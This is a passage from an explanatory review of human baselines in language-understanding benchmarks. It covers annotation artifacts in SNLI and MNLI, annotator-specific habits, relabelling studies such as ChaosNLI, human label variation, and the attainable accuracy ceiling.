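The majority answer differed from the reference label on three of the six pairs. Of the 149 individual answers, 78 (52%) matched the label, barely above chance. Two participants chosen at random would agree on only 57% of these pairs.

These percentages don't represent the whole dataset. Six pairs are far too few, and they are much harder than usual, since the four original annotators scored 80% on larger random samples. The selection was probably not random either, because the three pairs on which the majority rejected the label all appear in the audit's list of problematic examples. Declerck and colleagues also don't report how many participants were native speakers of English.

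The experiment shows that people who work with language for a living disagree about some pairs. A system that matched all six labels would score far higher than the average participant. Its advantage would come from knowing how dictionaries separate the senses of "fall" and "picture", and would be little evidence that it understood the sentences better.

### Whether a system should have to explain itself

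Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance by the language models of the time. They also concede that, without properly run comparisons, they can't claim that people are better. They are right to concede this, given the sample sizes and the features of SuperGLUE that favour people.

They also say that a system should be able to explain the inferences behind its answers before anyone claims it is superhuman. Explanations might reveal that a system gets the right answer by a shortcut. They give the example of Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton, who found in 2018 that several question-answering systems were picking the candidate that best matched their stored knowledge, without doing any reading. None of the papers that introduced those systems had considered this possibility. But Kaushik and Lipton discovered it by analysing the systems' behaviour,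 without needing the systems to explain anything.

The demand also sets a standard that the human baselines don't meet, since the procedures in the audit score annotators' answers, not their reasons. Declerck and colleagues admit that even people find it hard to give an informative explanation of why one sentence follows from another. They also cite Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov as a case where researchers compared a machine with the best available human. Deep Blue won without explaining its moves, and nobody thinks it has to explain them for the win to count.

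The condition is too strong for a claim about accuracy on a task. It makes more sense for a claim about understanding, but a fluent explanation would not be enough to support one. The audit cites evidence that models can produce contradictory explanations of the same input and that their explanations often don't reflect how they reached the answer. Chat models now explain almost anything on request, so the condition is easy to meet nominally. A better way to find shortcuts is to change the input and check whether the answer changes as it should, as HANS does for word overlap. Asking annotators for explanations is more promising, because their reasons would show which items have more than one sensible reading.

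### Human baselines since the audit

Some newer benchmarks avoid specific flaws that the audit found. For *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, 24 people with normal hearing each answered 100 questions from a set of 640. The comparison scores models on the same 640 questions and averages the results in the same way, so neither sampling nor voting can favour humans or models. *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, reports each annotator's accuracy on the same 300 questions. The five annotators scored between 84.3% and 86.7%, so readers can see that no unusually careless or brilliant person skewed the human score. Readers would also need the individual answers, which Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing, to work out how a panel vote would have scored.

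Other teams take their human scores from earlier studies. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments, takes 24 of its 31 human baselines for one level of the benchmark from the original participants' data. For a picture-recognition task, it had only published statistics, and its pictures are probably easier than the original study's photographs. People would probably beat the published baseline on the new version. *CogArena* states that this makes the comparison favor the agents, but few benchmark papers report the direction of such a bias.

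Developers' own reports are less consistent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the model's test, and explain why if they have no human baseline. These details let readers judge how weak a baseline is, though they don't make it stronger. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three frontier model reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found noticeable differences between its criteria and what the developers had reported.

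Even when people and systems are tested under the same conditions, researchers must still choose which people to compare with. Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers settle for a vague human baseline, whereas chess researchers could use the world champion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, examples and tools as the system. A system could easily beat such a sample and still be worse than any specialist.

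The AI tools available to human participants are becoming a separate problem for human baselines. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build a working AI agent, two people attempted each task under conditions close to the system's, with a soft limit of four hours. Both could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the system's builds. The system's score was the mean of three successful builds, and it trailed the better of the two people on most tasks. Taking the better of two human attempts favours people, while counting only successful builds may favour the system.

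## Testing whether models learn particular annotators' habits

Models may have beaten people on Quora and MultiRC because they had learned conventions that a newcomer could not know. The evidence for this was indirect and came from patterns in the scores and labels that looked odd. Researchers have also tested the idea directly by hiding part of each item from the model, giving it the identity of the item's writer, and evaluating it on items by people whose work was not in its training data.

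Part of a model's score may come from learning annotators' habits, which carry over from the training set to the test set because the same people made both. If so, the model should lose more accuracy than a human reader does when new people make the test set.

Annotators can have habits in how they label items and, on many benchmarks, in how they write them. Someone who marks every comment with a swear word as toxic has a labelling habit. Writing habits can arise in inference datasets such as SNLI and MNLI, where crowdworkers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three more (hypotheses): one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers knew each hypothesis's label before writing it. If a worker in a hurry uses "nobody" in every false hypothesis, a model can use that word to predict the label.

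A model can score higher than people by learning a writer's habits. Suppose that on 10% of items, careful readers can't tell which of two labels the writer intended, so they guess and match the reference half the time. A model that has learned the writer's usual phrases might match it 70% of the time. That would put its score on the whole test two percentage points above theirs, without it understanding any sentence better than they do.

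### Guessing the label without the premise

The best-known evidence of annotators' writing habits comes from models given only the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple text classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the label this way. On SNLI, whose premises are Flickr photo captions, fastText was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets, it was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

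The words that gave labels away in SNLI suggest how the workers saved time:

| Label | Telltale words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors | Replace "dog", "guitar" or "beach" with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, because | Add a detail or a reason that the caption doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat | Deny the caption, put the person to sleep or swap the dog for a cat |

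Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted such words. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. But no single word explains much of fastText's score. The five words that Gururangan and colleagues list as the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of its contradictions. Length also helps predict the label, because half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

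A model can also do well without the premise for reasons that have nothing to do with annotators. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. One of the six, SPR, consists of automatically generated statements such as "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false. The model scored 86.6% on SPR, six points above the best published system that used both the premise and the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone is enough to answer many of these items, because people are sentient and campaigns aren't.

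The ten datasets also help to separate the effects of writing hypotheses from those of labelling pairs. People wrote the hypotheses for only two of them, SNLI and MNLI, where the hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 35 and 20 points. On five others, where people only labelled ready-made pairs, the model gained 6.5 points on one, 5.4 on another and nothing on the other three. This suggests that most of the cues come from writing. However, the four datasets on which the model gained nothing are the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so it may have had too few examples to learn any cues. One of the four is SICK, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation helped to predict its labels.

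### How much the cues are worth

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether proper inference systems used the same cues by dividing the test items into "easy" ones, which fastText got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three systems, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues and that researchers had overestimated progress.

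The gap suggests that DIIN relies partly on the cues fastText uses, but a system that used only those cues would get every hard item wrong by construction, and DIIN got almost three quarters of them right. The easy items may also be easier for anyone, whether or not their wording reveals the label. For example, "There are animals outdoors" is simple to check against a caption about dogs in a field.

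Later systems improved most on the hard items. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 92.6% on SNLI as a whole and 84.7% on the hard items after training on several inference datasets. It beat DIIN by 6.1 points overall and by 12 points on the hard items. These make up a third of the test, so about four of the six points came from items on which fastText's cues lead to the wrong label. Trained on hypotheses alone, RoBERTa scored just under 72%, not much above the 69% of Poliak and colleagues' older model, so its improvement must have come mainly from using both sentences.

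*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) provides more recent evidence for the same conclusion. It describes a training method that gives less weight to examples with strong cues in the hypothesis. The model's accuracy on SNLI was 0.2 points higher with this reweighting than without it. If the cues had contributed much to the score, reweighting should have lowered it, although the model may still have used them to some extent.

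### Patterns from the instructions

Some annotators' habits come from the benchmark's instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the finished dataset. In the neutral example, puppies were running "to catch a stick", and workers then wrote many neutral sentences that add a purpose.

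Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the examples in the instructions for 14 benchmarks with the items that workers then wrote. For each benchmark, they picked the most common phrase pattern in the instructions. On average, 73% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the workers' items followed it. The instructions for MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, had three example questions about duration. All three used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions about duration in the test. For MC-TACO and one other benchmark, they also compared items that workers wrote with and without examples in the instructions. The pattern was much less common without examples, so the instructions were at least part of the cause.

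Unlike "nobody", which gives away an answer, "how long" makes the test narrower, so a model can score well by practising one kind of question. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, a Google language model, on the full training sets and compared their F1 on test questions with and without the pattern. On the six benchmarks where they tested both sizes, the smaller model scored 5.2 points higher on questions with the pattern, and the larger one 1.4 points higher. They take this as evidence of inflated scores, but the questions with the pattern could also be easier for everybody. Ruling that out would require human scores on both kinds of question.

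Testing a model on new annotators' work won't expose this kind of habit, since new annotators given the same instructions will probably copy the same examples.

### Telling the model who wrote the item

Hundreds of workers share the habit of using "nobody" to contradict a caption, but Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for habits of individual workers. They used MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA, whose questions are each based on a scientific fact, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. Workers wrote the items in all three datasets, and records show who wrote each one. A few workers wrote much of the data. In CommonsenseQA, for example, five of the 132 workers wrote about 70% of the questions.

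All the experiments used the smaller version of BERT. In one, Geva and colleagues put a code for the writer in front of each item. In another, BERT had to predict from the text which of the five most productive writers had written an item, or that none of them had. They then tested BERT on writers whose items were not in the training set and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size. They ran this test five times with a single productive writer as the test set each time, and five times with a group of five occasional writers.

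| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the top five | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's code | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with the writer's code | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| F1 at recognising top writers | below 0.5 | 0.8 for the top writer | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Change on one new, productive writer: mean (range) | +0.6 (−3.0 to +4.6) | −1.8 (−13.5 to +8.2) | +1.4 (−3.8 to +7.7) |
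| Change on five new, occasional writers: mean (range) | −0.8 (−4.6 to +2.5) | −16.7 (−23.3 to −12.4) | −1.1 (−9.5 to +6.5) |

The code improved accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). The gain on MNLI is only 1.6 points but almost certainly real. Workers were supposed to write one sentence for each label, so knowing only who wrote a sentence should barely help predict its label. The code must therefore have helped BERT interpret each writer's wording.

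Ordinary benchmarks don't include a code identifying who wrote each example, but BERT could often recognise productive writers of multiple-choice questions from the text alone. It was much worse at this on MNLI, where more people shared the work.

The tests on new writers gave a consistent result only for OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell in all five trials with occasional writers. On the other two datasets, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The trials with occasional writers were very noisy for the question datasets because some test sets had only about 44 questions.

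Accuracy can also fall because a new writer's questions are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved between 10% and 30% of a productive writer's items into the training set, keeping the set the same size. This should have made little difference if difficulty alone explained the drop. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five top writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It hardly changed on MNLI, where Geva and colleagues attribute most of the differences between writers to difficulty.

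This is good evidence that BERT learned something specific to the writers of the two question datasets, but what it learned may not all have been style. One person's questions may share subject matter, so training on some of them could help with the content of the rest. Geva and colleagues ran this check only for productive writers, so harder questions could still explain the large drops in performance on questions by OpenBookQA's occasional writers.

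### New writers for the same benchmark

Geva and colleagues recommended that benchmark builders use different annotators for the training and test sets. Nie and colleagues did this for part of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), an inference dataset whose crowdworkers tried to write hypotheses that a model would get wrong. Some workers' items appear only in the test set. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set but 49.7% on these workers' items. Two other models scored 3.1 and 5.1 points lower on these items than on the whole set.

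Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible and infer that the models don't rely too much on writing style. Their own results for BERT suggest otherwise. They collected ANLI in three rounds and added each round to BERT's training data in turn:

| BERT's training data | Whole ANLI test | New writers only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 19.8% | 19.9% | +0.1 |
| Plus round 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% | −0.8 |
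| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 44.6% | 43.2% | −1.4 |
| Plus all three rounds | 50.5% | 46.3% | −4.2 |

The new writers' items were no harder for a version of BERT that had never trained on ANLI. The gap appeared only as BERT learned from the other writers, as the hypothesis predicts. But the workers chose items that fooled models like BERT, which pushed the scores in the first row below the 33% that guessing would give. Scores that low might hide a real difference in difficulty.

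Neither ANLI nor the experiments by Geva and colleagues can show how much of a lead over people comes from annotators' habits. On MNLI, for example, their BERT was about nine points behind the crowdworker panel that Nangia and Bowman tested, so it had no lead to explain. To measure the contribution of habits, researchers would need scores for people and models on both kinds of item:

part of the lead due to habits = (model − people, familiar annotators) − (model − people, new annotators)

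Subtracting the human scores corrects for new items that are harder for everyone.

SQuAD comes closest to such a test. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues recruited crowdworkers to write and answer 7,938 new questions about Wikipedia articles, using the original instructions and interface. The researchers also answered questions from both the original and new sets themselves. XLNet, the best of more than 100 systems, fell from 95.1 F1 on the original questions to 92.3 on the new ones, while the researchers fell from 95.1 to 92.4. By the formula, the original workers' habits added 0.1 points to XLNet's score, well within the margin of error.

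But the formula detects only habits that differ between the old and new workers. It would miss any that came from the instructions, because those would have carried over to the new questions. The researchers had also practised on 500 training questions and checked their answers against the references, so they had learned SQuAD's conventions too. We can therefore learn little from the result about XLNet's lead over crowdworkers, who had no such practice.

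### Labelling habits in language models

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, could learn particular annotators' labelling habits. The study combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The model had to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or a number that identified the annotator.

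When the same annotators appeared in the training and test sets, the annotator's number improved predictions much more than the demographic details did. When the test annotators were new, neither improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. The model had learned how particular people rate texts but almost nothing about how groups, such as older women, rate them. The small benefit of demographic details came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of them, because those details identified the individual. A smaller set of experiments with another model, Mistral 7B, gave very similar results.

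So a language model can learn individual annotators' labelling habits, but this doesn't help it predict new annotators' labels. The experiment doesn't show that learning these habits raises scores on an ordinary benchmark, where the model isn't told who labelled an item and the reference often combines several people's labels. Combining labels partly cancels out individual habits, but not habits the whole pool shares. The experiment can't isolate those shared habits, because the text-only version could learn them too and the new annotators came from the same pool.

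A model that hasn't been fine-tuned on a dataset has less opportunity to learn its annotators' habits. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), a Llama model without such training was consistently the worst at predicting annotators' ratings, and fine-tuning brought it closer to the other methods. Annotators' habits are therefore more likely to explain the records of fine-tuned systems on SQuAD and GLUE than to explain a high score by a chatbot that is only given the question. However, the chatbot may have seen the benchmark's examples in its original training data.

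Language models also have writing habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three language models write hypotheses and found that classifiers could often guess the label without the premise, as they can with human-written ones. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI. So if language models write a benchmark's items, using different models for the training and test sets may not remove the habits they share.

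### Relabelling by a fresh panel

In another test, new people label the same items, and researchers compare the model's score with a held-out annotator score from the new panel.

In the earlier toxicity example, a program that only looks for swear words matches an original annotator on 90% of comments, while a careful reader matches on 63%. The program is right on 70% of comments. If five other careful readers relabel the comments and make their mistakes independently, the program matches their majority label on 69.7% of comments, and the careful reader matches it on 89.3%. The program goes from 27 points ahead of the careful reader to about 20 points behind.

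The most informative items are those on which the new panel rejects the old label. If a model still gives the old label on most of them, it has probably learned something about the original annotators that the new panel doesn't know or doesn't accept. A rough version of this check is possible on the Quora pairs where all five of Nangia and Bowman's workers agreed with each other. The workers disagreed with the reference label on 10.6% of these pairs and BERT on only 7.5%, so BERT must have given Quora's label against all five workers on at least 3.1%. These figures don't show whether Quora or the workers were right.

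Relabelling also limits how much a model can gain from learning writers' habits. The word "nobody" will still be in the sentence, but a model that correctly guesses the writer's intention is no longer marked correct if the new readers interpret the sentence differently.

The choice of panel can decide the result. People given few instructions may disagree with the old labels because they don't understand the task, as may have happened with Quora. But if they practise on hundreds of old labels, they may pick up the habits that the test is supposed to remove. One compromise is to give the panel the written guidelines but none of the old labels.

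The panel also shouldn't see any model's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had people label 200 quotes with a set of 20 labels, either unaided or after seeing a model's suggestions. Against the majority labels of the unaided group, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Both models scored significantly higher when the reference labels came from people who had reviewed model suggestions. A benchmark builder who relabels old data with AI assistance could therefore replace the original annotators' habits with the model's.

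## ChaosNLI: a hundred annotators per item

A new panel of five annotators can overturn an old label by chance, but a panel of a hundred rarely will unless opinion is almost evenly divided. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, about two thirds of them from SNLI and MNLI, and called the dataset ChaosNLI. With so many labels per item, researchers can see how annotators split and calculate the highest expected score a model could get against their labels.

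### Five labels per pair

In SNLI, the worker who wrote a hypothesis also supplied its first label. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reports that four other workers then labeled about 10% of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets. The reference label for these pairs is the one that at least three of the five workers chose. About 2% of these pairs had no such label, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments. The other 90% of the dataset is all training data, and each pair has only the label its writer had in mind. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes the same five-label procedure for MNLI.

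Single annotators matched SNLI's reference label 89.0% of the time. This rate is inflated because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the reference. All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of the pairs. Together, these figures imply that about a quarter of the pairs split four to one and the winning label got only three votes on about 14%. Two annotators therefore gave the same label about 80% of the time. An annotator matched the majority of the other four about 85% of the time, counting a tie as half a match.

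### New labels for the divided pairs

Nie and colleagues relabelled only those pairs in the SNLI and MNLI development sets whose reference label had won with three votes out of five. They also relabelled the whole development set of αNLI, where each item originally had one label. In αNLI, the reader gets the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between.

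ChaosNLI screened out careless workers using separate check items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed. Disagreement on the main items couldn't be used for screening, because it was what the study wanted to measure. Workers on the SNLI and MNLI pairs had to get five check items right before starting, and 39.9% failed. About one in ten later items was a hidden check, and anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75% could not continue. Average accuracy on the checks settled at about 92%.

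Nie and colleagues also recruited a second panel, with no members from the first, to give another 100 labels per item to 200 items from each set. The table compares the second panel's majority labels and the larger RoBERTa model's answers with the old and new reference labels.

| | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,532 | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| New majority differs from old reference | 10.6% | 25.0% | 31.8% |
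| RoBERTa matches old reference | 85.3% | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| RoBERTa matches new majority | 83.7% | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Second panel matches old reference | 88.5% | 77.5% | 66% |
| Second panel matches new majority | 97% | 94% | 86% |

The 25% and 31.8% apply only to the most divided pairs. If no other labels changed, the hundred annotators would have overturned 3.8% of the labels in SNLI's development set and 5.1% of those in MNLI's. The true shares are probably a little higher, since some four-to-one majorities would change too.

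Selecting divided pairs also picks up items whose original labels were unrepresentative by chance. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five labels were entailment, but 93 of the hundred new annotators chose neutral. At those odds, five people would produce a majority for entailment only about three times in a thousand. But in a set of 10,000 pairs, some such majorities are bound to occur, and ChaosNLI includes them because it selects divided pairs. The αNLI figure doesn't have this problem, although a reference based on one person's label is easier to overturn.

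Nie and colleagues then grouped the items by how evenly the new labels split. Model accuracy against the new majority fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. Most models scored below 60% on the most divided items. Nie and colleagues expect most ordinary SNLI and MNLI pairs to have high agreement, so the most divided group would be a much smaller part of the full development sets than of ChaosNLI.

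Part of the fall is also unavoidable. In one pair, the caption describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral, so any reference label for this pair is arbitrary. Nie and colleagues conclude that a model's answer to a low-agreement item is no more than a random guess at the majority opinion, and they question whether further progress on such items is worth measuring. That conclusion is too strong for MNLI as a whole, because most of the majorities were stable enough to learn. The second panel matched the first panel's majority on 86% of these contested pairs, over 20 points more than any model did.

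### Which side the models took

A model gets the same result against the old label and the new majority label on every item where the two match, so any difference between its two overall scores must come from the items whose labels changed.

On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 3.8 points higher against the new labels. Among the 378 pairs whose label changed, it matched the new label on about 57 more pairs than it matched the old one. All nine models in the study scored higher against the new SNLI labels, although they had trained on the old kind. One would expect this if training on many people's labels averages out their mistakes.

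On MNLI, all nine models scored lower against the new labels. On the 508 pairs whose label changed, RoBERTa's predictions matched the old label about 62 more times than the new one. If the old labels had differed from the new ones only through random mistakes, its score should have risen. Entailment made up 31% of the individual labels for these pairs in the original MNLI data but 40% in the new data, while neutral fell from 45% to 39%. The new annotators seem to have had a looser standard for entailment, while the models' predictions followed the older one. Nie and colleagues suggest that MNLI's mix of genres may explain the shift, but they leave the reason open.

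How RoBERTa compares with people also depends on the reference labels. Against the old MNLI labels, RoBERTa scored 67.4% and the majority vote of a hundred new annotators scored 66%. The human figure comes from only 200 items, so this is a tie. Against the new labels, RoBERTa was more than 22 points behind people.

### More annotators and more context

If disagreement were only noise, ratings of an item should cluster around a single value, and more ratings should locate that value more precisely. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five inference datasets. Fifty people rated each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters and unusable ratings left an average of 39 ratings for each of 496 pairs.

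They set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted the ratings they had set aside. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the ratings formed a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. Models with the extra clusters generally predicted the unseen ratings better, so the clusters weren't accidents of the sample. For example, people divided over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. More annotators would give a better estimate of that division but wouldn't remove it.

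Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They were testing whether people disagree because an isolated sentence leaves out details that each reader fills in differently. They showed raters two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence, and the variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters generally agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many thought the text ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group stayed neutral.

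Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this experiment exploratory, partly because longer texts demand more of raters and could make their answers noisier. Their measure of separate clusters rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but only to 0.22 for paragraphs, so the extra variance from sentences to paragraphs may be mostly due to fatigue.

They also compared BERT with their raters on 100 pairs from each dataset, dividing the slider into three equal parts to get labels. On SNLI, the raters' majority matched the original labels on 79% of the pairs, and BERT matched them on 89%. On MNLI, the figures were 71% and 82%. BERT matched the raters' majority on only 83% of the SNLI pairs and 69% of the MNLI pairs. Against the original labels, a panel of dozens of people thus scored about ten points below BERT on a task defined by human judgement. Some of that gap may come from the slider, since the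 raters did not choose among the three labels directly.

### Variation or error

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a common name for the kind of disagreement that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found, which persists among careful annotators because an item admits more than one reading. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. For example, if someone asks "Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", listeners can reasonably take that as a yes or a no. A single reference label works well for whether a picture contains a bird, but poorly for an exchange like this one. Plank therefore urges benchmark builders to publish every annotator's label.

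Others regard much disagreement as error and take a majority vote or, like Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, remove the items on which annotators disagree. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a case that supports them. Complement coercion occurs when a sentence leaves out an activity, as in "She started the book", which could mean reading or writing it. Crowdworkers disagreed about what followed from such sentences because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario. Typically only one label was correct, so keeping the full split of labels would preserve their mistakes.

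Annotators got about 8% of ChaosNLI's easy hidden checks wrong, which gives a rough idea of how much disagreement careless mistakes could produce. At that rate, mistakes alone could explain the 93–7 split over the woman with headphones, but not the 50–50 split over the parachute. If every SNLI pair had one clear answer and the original annotators also made mistakes 8% of the time, about 5% of pairs would have a reference label with only three votes. The actual share is about 14%, so mistakes might explain a third of these pairs, though the original annotators were different people and may have been more or less careful. Plank lists separating mistakes from genuine variation as an open problem.

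### The attainable ceiling

The highest score a model can expect depends only on how annotators split, whether they split because of errors or because of different readings. Suppose annotators label a pair neutral with probability 0.6, entailment with probability 0.3 and contradiction with probability 0.1. Two of them agree with probability

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

A model that always answers "neutral" agrees with a new annotator 60% of the time. A model that gives the three answers with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* agrees at a rate of 0.6*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*c*. This is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so no strategy can do better than 60%. An annotator is like a model whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which agrees only 46% of the time because it sometimes gives the rarer answers.

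In general, agreement between two annotators is the sum of the squared label probabilities, and the ceiling is the largest probability. The figures for a whole dataset are the averages of these over its items. The ceiling is never below the agreement, and equals it only if annotators split evenly among the labels they use, as when everyone gives the same label or two labels get half the votes each. The ceiling also can't exceed the square root of the agreement, because the square of the largest probability is one of the terms in the sum. In SNLI, where two annotators agree about 80% of the time, the ceiling against one new annotator is therefore between 80% and 89%.

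A score of 55% on items like the one in the example is ordinary. It is nine points above human agreement, but a model can reach it just by naming the commonest label most of the time. An expected score above 60% is impossible if the model knows nothing about who the new annotators are. If someone measures one anyway, there are three likely explanations:

- **Chance.** With 500 such items, the margin of error is about four points either way, so 63% would be unremarkable and 70% would not.
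- **Leaked labels.** The model may have seen the test labels during training.
- **Fitting to particular annotators.** Suppose 60% of annotators always answer "neutral" to such items, 30% always answer "entailment" and 10% always answer "contradiction". A model that could tell who had labelled each item could match every label.

As with the program that only looks for swear words, a score at the ceiling doesn't mean that the answers are true.

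The ceiling rises when the reference is a majority label, because the most common choice is more likely to win a vote than to come up in a single draw. The next table uses the same probabilities, with ties broken at random.

| Reference label | Held-out annotator scores | Attainable ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 46% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 49% | 68% |
| Majority of five | 52% | 75% |
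| Majority of 25 | about 58% | about 95% |
| Majority of 100 | 60% | over 99% |

SNLI drops pairs without three matching votes. That rule would remove 15% of such items and raise the ceiling for a panel of five to 80%. A large panel doesn't raise the ceiling for the parachute example, because an even split between two labels keeps it at 50% however many people vote.

These calculations treat the probabilities as known. With only a few labels per item, the largest observed share tends to overstate the largest probability, so a ceiling for an ordinary dataset needs a correction.

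### Predicting the whole split

A model can reach the ceiling on accuracy without predicting how divided people are. On the 60–30–10 pair, it could assign neutral a probability of 100% and still get the highest attainable score. Nie and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that models assigned to the three labels with the shares of annotators who chose them. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

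| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Second panel of 100 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Best model | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Equal probability for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MNLI pairs, no model matched the split among annotators better than a baseline that gave each label a probability of one third. The most accurate models also weren't the closest to the human split. On MNLI, the smaller version of BERT came closest but had the second-lowest accuracy. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had already found that BERT's probabilities poorly predicted how people divide. These models were trained on single labels, which did little to teach them the minority's view.

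Researchers still use ChaosNLI to study ambiguous items. For example, *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which is about aligning language models with ambiguous labels, uses ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI pairs. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) addresses the related problem of predicting when people who rate items on a scale will disagree.

### How many labels an item needs

Estimating a 60% share to within ten points takes about 100 labels. With 25 labels the margin is about 19 points, and with five it is about 43. Collecting 100 labels per item is too expensive for most benchmarks, but many need only enough labels to tell which of two models is better.

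In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study when a significance test can tell two models apart. They fitted a statistical model to real ratings and used it to simulate a large panel of raters, a model that answers exactly as the panel does and a slightly worse model. They then varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item weren't enough. With 1,000 items and a score based on the average error in the ratings, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item. But when the score was the share of items on which one model came closer to the panel, extra items helped more than extra ratings per item.

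In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues extended this work to labels in fixed categories. They found that collecting more labels per item improved the reliability of comparisons more than adding items did. As few as 1,000 labels in total could capture how people disagree, provided each item had more than ten.

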